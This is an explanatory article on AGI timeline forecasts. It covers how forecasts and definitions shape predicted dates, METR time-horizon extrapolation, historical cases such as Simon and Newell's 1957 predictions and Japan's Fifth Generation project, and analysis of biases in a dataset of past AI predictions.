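# AGI Within 10 to 15 Years: Expert Forecasts, the Roadmaps Behind Them and Their Track Record

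## What an AGI forecast states and what a roadmap adds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when it will arrive. As of December 2026, forecasts range from 2027, the date given in the scenario *AI 2027*, to about 2050, the median of a large expert panel. A forecast of 10 to 15 years falls between the two. People in the field call such a date a timeline. Some timelines are based on a plan for building AGI, some on a measured trend, and some on little more than a general impression of progress. A plan gives readers something to test before the forecast year arrives, which a date alone does not.

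### A date stands for a spread of probability

A forecaster who answers "2040" seldom means that AGI will arrive in 2040. The year is usually a median date, the point by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Behind it lies a probability for every other year, and a share for the chance that AGI never comes. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs:

| AGI arrives | Probability |
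|---|---|
| by 2030 | 10% |
| by 2040 | 50% |
| by 2060 | 75% |
| by 2100 | 85% |
| later, or never | 15% |

A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and some chance of never arriving. If three journalists each reported a different part of this forecast, their headlines would seem to disagree. AGI arriving in 2030 would not prove her wrong, since she gave it a one in ten chance. Another forecaster might share her median of 2040 but give a 40% chance by 2030, which is a very different forecast for a government planning the next four years.

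The wording of the question also changes the date. Suppose an interviewer asks when AGI will come if it comes before 2100. The forecaster then sets aside the 15% chance that it doesn't and looks for the year by which her probability reaches 42.5%, half of the remaining 85%. If her probability rises evenly through the 2030s, that year is 2038, two years earlier than her unconditional median, although her beliefs haven't changed. Someone who gives AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no unconditional median date but could still answer the conditional question with a year. The expert panel's 2050 is a conditional date, so an unconditional one would be later.

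### What has to arrive

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual AI survey that ends with predictions for the following twelve months. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) contains nine. Eight describe events, such as a US state passing a law that requires businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. The full text of the ninth, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, is "AGI 2027."

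The State of AI Report's own rule is that a prediction needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one has only a deadline. The year before, the report had predicted that a major retailer would draw more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. Because that prediction set numerical thresholds, it could be judged clearly. Some agent shopping took place, but there was no evidence that either figure had been reached, so the prediction was recorded as a miss.

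*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone could grade the AGI 2027 prediction, finds only one reason given for it, that AI is advancing very fast. The prediction doesn't define AGI, so at the end of 2027 one reader could say that AGI is here and another that it is far off, and no evidence would settle the matter. Lee suggests that omitting the definition may be honest, since the choice of definition does much to determine the date, and that the prediction may have been meant more to mark an anniversary than to measure anything.

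The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the system behind the panel's 2050 forecast as one that is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Each condition affects the date. Slow progress in robotics cannot delay it, because physical work is excluded. The cost limit rules out a laboratory demonstration too expensive for any employer, and because the standard applies to every such occupation, a single one that is hard to automate can push the date back.

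Other forecasters define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. One, close to the definition in OpenAI's charter, is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another is based on scores in ten areas of human cognition, on which the 2023 model GPT-4 gets 27% and its successor GPT-5 gets 57%. A third, "transformative AI", is defined by a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution, whatever the system's abilities. The same label can also have more than one definition. "High-level machine intelligence" has meant both a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person and one that outperforms people at every task. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast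 was 2047 when the question asked about every task and 2116 when it asked about every occupation.

A definition can also be both too strict and too loose. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part test for AGI that includes general robotic skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system able to do remote jobs or speed up science could fail that test on robotics alone. But the test doesn't cover long projects or new scientific ideas, so another system might pass it and still be unable to do most remote work.

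An AGI forecast also depends on how far the technology has to have spread. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in widespread products and from a measurable effect on the economy or national security. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AGI may not take as long to affect the economy. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

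### Forecasts, targets, scenarios, agendas and roadmaps

A forecast states how likely something is, while a company target states what an organisation intends to do. Managers may sensibly announce a target they expect to miss, because a date focuses staff and attracts money. The two are easy to confuse when the same person issues both. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of models, but warns that they also have the strongest incentive to talk it up. Sarma and colleagues call the relation between investment and timelines circular, because the biggest investors are often the firms with the boldest timelines, so the companies' spending does not independently confirm their dates.

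A scenario follows one path in detail. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI moving from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. A path this detailed is less probable than the general outcome it leads to, and its writers may well hold a different median, as lead author Daniel Kokotajlo did. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), his forecast before November 2026 gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. But the detail makes a scenario easy to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace depicted, and a preliminary update in July raised that figure to about 75%.

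A research agenda is a list of problems that someone thinks are worth solving. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose programme Sarma and colleagues summarise, argues that today's language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and he proposes a different design that learns by observation. He gives only a loose date of several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. The agenda would be no worse if that date slipped by twenty years.

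A roadmap takes on more than any of these. It sets out the way from today's systems to the goal, and four tests show how far a plan deserves the name:

1. **The plan names its steps.** "More research" is not a step. "An AI that remembers what it learned on last month's job" is.
2. **The steps together would suffice for the goal.** Someone who completed all of them would have AGI, by the plan's own definition.
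3. **There is a known way to take each step.** It may be slow or expensive, but nobody has to discover it first.
4. **Outsiders can check progress against dates.** The plan attaches a time and an observable result to at least some of its steps.

The second test is the hardest for AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe the main dispute in the field as whether larger, modestly improved versions of current systems will be enough or something fundamental is missing. The abilities of current systems do not settle this dispute because they are so uneven. A system that surpasses people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

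Some plans that look like pure engineering fail the third test. Larger language models need more training text, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public human writing between 2026 and 2032. It is an open question whether AI-generated text can fully make up the shortfall, so a plan that depends on it contains a step that nobody yet knows how to complete.

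### Trends without plans, and plans without dates

A forecast need not do well on any of the four tests. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, let people predict the power of future computers without knowing how anyone would make the chips. It later became a plan as well. By 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for technology roadmaps, and firms invested to keep pace with it. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AGI forecasts may also help bring about what they predict, by attracting money and talent.

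The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the nearest thing AGI forecasting has to Moore's Law. Testers give AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and rate each task by how long the people took. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Because length is measured by how long people take, the AI may finish much sooner than its horizon suggests. The same system has a shorter horizon if it must succeed 80% of the time.

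If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a date follows from one line of arithmetic:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

In December 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. A 40-hour working week is about eight times that, or three doublings. At the average rate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 40 hours in September 2027. At the more recent rate of about four months, it would do so in December 2026. The choice of doubling time moves the date by nine months, even for a target only three doublings away.

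The doubling time is uncertain because the estimates depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

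A larger difficulty is that the trend is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement, and that models did poorly on it. They had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Extending the curve can therefore give a rough date for when models will complete a 40-hour software task, but to forecast a date for AGI, one also needs an argument that the remaining abilities will follow.

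Conversely, a plan has no credible date whenever one of its steps is to find something out. If a plan has three such steps, taken in order, and each could take from two to twenty years, the whole plan could take anywhere from six to sixty years. Even if the steps are exactly right, a reader might learn almost nothing from them about when the plan will be completed.

### How forecasters reach their dates, and why nobody can score them yet

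Sarma and colleagues sort the main forecasting methods into four groups. (Language models drafted most of their review, and researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) Surveys collect the views of AI researchers, who know the technology but whose answers vary with the wording of the questions. Crowd platforms and prediction markets combine many people's forecasts and update quickly on news, though traders have little reason to tie up money for decades in a bet on AGI. Compute-centric models estimate how much computation AGI would need, often by analogy with the brain, and project when developers will have it. Modest changes to assumptions about the brain can shift the projected date by decades. Trend extrapolation, as with the time horizon, assumes that progress will neither stall nor jump.

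Over the past five years all of these methods have moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues count as a strong signal. It is probably weaker than it looks because, as they note, forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. They rate the general shift "high" for robustness and any specific year "low".

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, would settle whose dates to trust. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with stated probabilities and known outcomes. The State of AI Report has an unusually open record, having graded 69 of its predictions and counted 33 (48%) as full hits. But those predictions carried no probabilities, so the hit rate can't show whether they were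 well calibrated.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate on, because AGI would arrive only once and has not yet arrived. A good record on questions about the next year may not carry over to an event without precedent. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether to trust AI researchers without forecasting training over skilled forecasters without AI training.

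Forecasts of nearer milestones have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR revisited predictions made on 14 January about software engineering in 2026. By February, those predictions already seemed much too conservative.

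## Two ten-year promises: Simon and Newell in 1957, Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1982

Nobody can score today's AGI forecasts yet, but the deadlines of some older AI forecasts have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years based on a few early programs. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers for AI, with a budget, stages and numerical targets. Both set ten-year deadlines for what they saw as large steps towards AGI, but neither set a firm date for AGI itself. Simon expected machines to handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", and the Japanese planners described the intelligence they wanted only in general terms.

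### Four predictions from a handful of programs

Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, and the society's journal printed it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). His listeners used mathematics to run factories and schedule production. Such problems are well structured, meaning that they can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are ill structured. In Simon's example, a manager drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words, not numbers. According to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon told the audience that researchers had begun to program computers for these problems too, using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

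Simon's main example was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw to prove mathematical theorems. It worked by trial and error. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, it compared its present state with the goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. Other researchers had a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned that such examples were "still very few". He based four predictions for 1967 on them and on the speed of research.

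| Prediction for 1967 | What existed in 1957 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Programs that knew the rudiments of chess | 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | The Logic Theorist | 1996 at the earliest, 29 years late |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having real aesthetic value | Music composed on the ILLIAC computer in Illinois | No agreed date, perhaps the 1990s |
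| Most psychological theories are computer programs, or statements about such programs | The Logic Theorist, as a model of human problem solving | In part, from the late 1970s |

Only the chess prediction has a clear fulfillment date, 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, though Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that the match was not for the official title. For the theorem prediction, Sullivan chose the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for more than 60 years when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved it. The program found the proof but did not come up with the question, and readers could dispute whether the result was important. The AI proofs of famous open problems in 2026 are clearly important.

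Whether the other two predictions came true is a matter of opinion. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used the ILLIAC computer to create the *ILLIAC Suite*, which the University of Illinois Distributed Museum calls the first computer-composed piece of music, and a judge whom Simon trusted found the computer's output aesthetically interesting. Sullivan could think of no work that had since won over the critics, though the music produced by the composer David Cope's programs is a candidate. In psychology, Gigerenzer and Goldstein blame the delay partly on unreliable computers. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in the mid-1960s, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours a week that the computer was in use, and by 1969 the centre had still run no simulations of thinking. Psychologists adopted the idea of the mind as a computer once they had personal computers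 of their own.

Simon never conceded that the predictions had failed. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His defense is reasonable if the test is whether computers would ever do these things, which many people doubted in 1957. But the two predictions whose fulfillment can be dated took about four times as long as forecast.

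### How common the optimism was

Simon made an even more famous forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when a book reprinted it, but he first published it in 1960. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI in the modern sense. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, meaning that they would do the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest.

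This context softens the economic forecast more than the technical one. People can keep a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, so the passage is compatible with machines that can do every job. No such machines existed twenty years after either publication date.

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, and described the robot as ready to roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.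 A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said the laboratory never demonstrated anything for him.

Minsky's own publications are a more reliable guide, and they are also optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

The mathematician I. J. Good published dated forecasts and revised them over time. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that the work would succeed within a century, which he thought only more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given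 in 1962.

Muehlhauser places the peak of such optimism between 1956 and 1973, and concludes that some, but not all, of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away. It is hard to tell how many did, because most early publications contain no timeline. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to write about it, so the surviving quotations probably overrepresent the optimists.

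The first known survey, from 1972, supports this reading. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence, and it came late in the period, when many researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was.

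### What critics said at the time

Some of the early criticism was mockery. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, answered the 1957 talk with a *Letter to the Editor* (1958) offering would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell answered each charge in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958), saying they used the words in exactly the sense that applies to people. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled that he saw the articles on the chess program behind the first prediction and laughed "because I knew too much about chess".

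Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more specific objection at a panel in 1961. He said that computers were good at long numerical calculations but poor at recognising patterns, judgement and insight. He suspected that those abilities needed a different type of machine, in which large groups of components shared a function and no single part had an easily described job, and that such a machine might be very difficult to invent. His description fits today's neural networks fairly well, but he did not foresee when they would arrive. In 1963 he wrote that he expected few spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in brain science.

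At the same panel, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a long critique of the field's methods, but AI researchers hardly responded. Muehlhauser finds the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He is less impressed by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 from a theorem in mathematical logic that machine intelligence was impossible, but didn't explain why the theorem did not also rule out human intelligence.

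Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for under 15 hours, mostly by talking with optimists, he might have come to share their optimism. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without knowing how the next 50 years turned out, so his account is weak evidence that an outsider could have avoided the error. It is better evidence that informed people disagreed, and that the critics had looked at what the programs could not do.

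### Japan's ten-year plan

By the early 1980s few AI researchers were forecasting human-level machines. Companies were investing in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to go much further. Its committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, and in April 1982 it opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project.

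Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, described computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn and make decisions. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes Moto-oka, chairman of ICOT's main committee, on improving computers' intelligence "to match that of a human being". Gaines traces these goals to a surplus of chips that only consumer markets could absorb. Consumers would buy only computers that anyone could use, which meant machines that understood speech, writing and images. This reasoning explains why Japan wanted such machines by the 1990s but gives no reason to think anyone could build them by then.

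The plan had three stages. The figures below come from an official overview by Koichi Furukawa, which Kahaner (1993) reproduces in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

| Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | 8 billion |
| 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 billion |
| 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | 21 billion |
| 1992 (added later) | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 billion |

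*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts total spending at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, close to the $450 million the government announced in 1981. The project was extended by one year. This is a good result for an ambitious research project and shows little sign of the planning fallacy.

ICOT bet on logic programming and parallel machines. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. Given that a sparrow is a bird and that birds lay eggs, it can conclude that sparrows lay eggs. Engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, an inference being roughly one if-then step. The big computers of the day performed no more than 100,000 per second, according to COMPUTE! (1983). ICOT aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that could perform between 100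 million and 1 billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

ICOT had chosen the language Prolog, which was hard to run on many processors at once. Prolog tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries the next, but undoing a choice on one processor can disrupt work on the others. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes the solution, called "committed choice", in which the computer takes the first rule whose opening condition holds and never goes back to try another. Kazunori Ueda designed a new language on this principle, and it became the core of the project's own language, KL1. Furukawa called it the project's most important achievement. Even the engineering half of the plan therefore depended on an invention that did not exist when the work began.

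### What ICOT had delivered by 1992

ICOT planned to have a sequential machine running at 30,000 inferences per second in December 1983, with the first parallel machine to follow from late 1984. By October 1989 it had a machine with 64 processors. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists about 1,000 processors by the end of the project, but they were spread over several machines, including one with 512 and another with 256. An evaluation by Feigenbaum and colleagues reports a measured speed of 150 million inferences per second, near the lower end of the planned range. ICOT also reported that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, about 86% of the ideal speed-up. Besides KL1, ICOT produced an operating system for parallel machines and demonstration programs for legal reasoning and genetics.

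The intelligent machines did not appear. *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the computer ICOT showed to American scientists that year didn't talk. The project's leaders acknowledged that the expected advances in AI had not come. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, said that the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming rather than understanding language. He was satisfied with the project by that standard, and one of the American hosts agreed that it was "pretty much on track". It could hardly have been on track if it were still judged by the earlier hope of translating between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy.

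Commercial use did not follow either. Shapiro, a computer scientist whose own work had influenced KL1, found in *Report* (1992) that ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown its approach to be practical, but not conclusively superior. He thought applications should come from people who needed them, but ICOT had developed its own in an artificial setting. Tick reported in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers praised the project's vision and thought the project had failed mainly because its machines could not compete on the market. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that Japan's computer manufacturers had become disenchanted, partly because Prolog was outside the mainstream.

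The *New York Times* story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* blames a change of direction in the computer industry during the project's ten years. The approach that looked wise in 1982 no longer matched the market by 1992, and the government offered to give the software away. Much of it ran only on ICOT's special machines, so a two-year follow-on project was meant to adapt it to ordinary ones. The lasting benefit may have been the training of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

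### Why the plan did not make the date credible

The Fifth Generation project's plan for machines and software was much better than its plan for intelligence, so a comparison should list the two in separate columns.

| Test of a roadmap | Simon and Newell | Fifth Generation machines and software | Fifth Generation intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names its steps | No, only results | Yes | No |
| The steps would suffice | No | Yes | No |
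| A known way to take each step | No | Mostly | No |
| Outsiders can check progress against dates | Yes for chess, loosely for the rest | Yes | Barely |

Simon and Newell did well only on the last test, and only because their predictions had a deadline. They didn't explain how a chess program would get from basic play to the championship. They reasoned from success on small problems, where it is easy to miss the main difficulty, which is how quickly the possibilities multiply. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two moves ahead, one by each side, means 900 lines of play. Four moves ahead means 810,000, and six means 729 million. A rule of thumb that discards enough bad lines to solve a small problem may be useless on one a few steps deeper. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called the mistake of treating success with a simple system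 as the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine the "first-step fallacy".

The four results would also not have added up to AGI. Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world but could do nothing else, so chess was not a fair substitute for the larger goal. It would have been if, as many early researchers believed, whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought.

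The Japanese planners avoided the first of these mistakes. They set a schedule for building a fast inference machine and largely kept to it. But such a machine draws conclusions from the knowledge that people have given it, and nobody knew how to give it common sense or the ability to learn as people do. John McCarthy, who had spent his career on common sense in computers, saw this within a year or so of the project's start. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he called building parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed at it. Common-sense reasoning, he wrote, needed "fundamental scientific discoveries which cannot be scheduled in advance". He had asked on a visit to ICOT who was working on the problem and was told that no one was.

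Suppose a forecaster in 1982 had given the machines a 90% chance of being ready by 1992, and the missing discoveries a 5% chance of being made by then. If the two are independent and an intelligent machine needs both, the chance of having one by 1992 is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. If the engineering were certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to 5%. Meeting every engineering milestone for ten years would therefore have barely changed the forecast for an intelligent machine, because nearly all the doubt was about the discoveries, which had no milestones.

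Adding detail to the rest of the plan would not have helped, and it could have done harm by making the final date look as solid as the early ones. ICOT added to the risk by drawing up the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the one before. This is a sensible way to manage research, but it let the goal drift towards whatever was going well.

Many of the people who publicised the project had reasons to accept its dates without question. MITI wanted to prove that Japan could do original science. McCarthy observed that Western computer scientists used the project to spur their colleagues and governments into action. Edward Feigenbaum, who warned Americans about the Japanese challenge, led one of the main groups working on expert systems. American companies formed a research consortium in response.

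McCarthy wanted the United States to respond by funding researchers who proposed their own goals, rather than by starting a crash programme like the Apollo moon landings. Apollo's planners could foresee the whole project from the start and cut whatever did not serve the plan. He thought such cuts would be disastrous in AI, because nobody could predict which research would matter.

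## Ninety-five past predictions tested for optimism bias

Two failed ten-year promises can't show that AI forecasters in general favour early dates, because people remember the famous failures best. A fairer test needs every available forecast, including the unremarkable ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried this with 95 forecasts made since 1950. They reported that predictors tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates look just like amateurs'. The evidence for the 15-to-25-year pattern is weak but still stands, while the comparison of experts with amateurs relied on a misread spreadsheet column.

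### How 257 statements became 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and collected 257 predictions about AI. Their definition of a prediction was broad enough to include the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies, according to *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012), an earlier write-up of the same data. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI or were specific enough for a reader to infer one.

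Hardly any of them stated a median, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- For a forecast of partial AI or of superintelligence, he used the date unchanged, since the list held about as many of one as of the other.

Converting some phrases to a number of years required judgement. "Within thirty years" becomes 15 years if it is read as a range and 30 if it is read as an end date. That 15-year difference is larger than the ten-year width of the cluster that is the main finding.

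The forecasts were often fifty years apart, and seven gave dates after 2100. Many of the predictors must therefore be badly wrong, whenever AGI arrives. The research group AI Impacts accepts this in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* but adds that the forecasts could still be informative when taken together, much as the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence of a preference for that range. Any set of forecasts will have a most common range, so a peak at 20 years is suspicious only if later forecasts also peak 20 years ahead.

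### The expert comparison that went wrong

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. In the expert group, 34% of predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% in the non-expert group, and the charts for the two groups looked almost identical. They concluded that experts probably arrived at their dates through the same psychological process as non-experts.

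Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The comparison of experts and non-experts apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. One of its eight values, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Exactly 62 entries had this value. An AI researcher who offered an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three other people were counted in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Marvin Minsky called made up.

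Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could make it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He thought three other reasons to distrust AI timelines still held: experts disagree widely, many past forecasts have failed, and psychologists would not expect anyone to become skilled at making them.

By the time Grace reported the error, AI Impacts, where she worked, had already cleaned the data for other purposes. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, surveys entered as if they were one person's forecast, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It adds a few forecasts that the first search had missed, for a total of 65. AI Impacts also reinterpreted each statement, recording the first year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI was more likely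 than not, and grouped the speakers by field. In the table below, the medians cover statements made since 2000, and the percentages come from a count that Armstrong supplied to replace the faulty charts.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year | Dated 10–25 years ahead | Dated over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
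| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differ by decades. With only six people in a group, one changed answer can move the median a long way, so the figures for futurists and others deserve little weight. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more reliable. For almost any date this century, the share who expected human-level AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers.

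### Five mechanisms behind one label

People usually attribute early forecast dates to optimism bias, the tendency to expect a hoped-for result sooner or with more confidence than the evidence warrants. The term covers several mechanisms that would produce different patterns in the data.

Pattie Maes of MIT once gathered public predictions that people would upload their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. Nobody kept her data. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, generalised this into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau: most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. This version is too easy to satisfy, because a thirty-year-old who expects AGI in 20 years fits it without any wishful thinking. In a stricter version, predicted dates cluster just before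 the predictor's death.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the gaps between AGI and death had been spread evenly over sixty years. AI Impacts tested the same idea using predictors' ages. Under the stricter version of the law, a thirty-year-old would predict AGI in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty, so age and predicted time to AGI would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

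This is good evidence that fear of death doesn't set AGI dates, but weaker evidence against other kinds of hope. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests also testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. If wishful thinking were the main influence on forecasts, people who dread AGI should give late dates, but some give very early ones. They may have reached those dates first and become frightened afterwards. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has more cause for alarm, and more reason to speak up, than someone who expects it in a hundred.

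The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. If it affects AGI forecasts, people trying to build AGI should predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people who are not. AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. But futurists, who weren't trying to build AGI, gave dates just as early, so something other than the planning fallacy can also produce early dates.

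Self-selection can bias a field's average forecast even if nobody in the field is biased, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of it. For example, if equally informed people make honest guesses spread evenly between 20 and 80 years, their average is 50. If only those who guess under 40 enter the field, the field's average is 30, and a journalist who interviews researchers will hear forecasts that are on average 20 years earlier than the whole group's.

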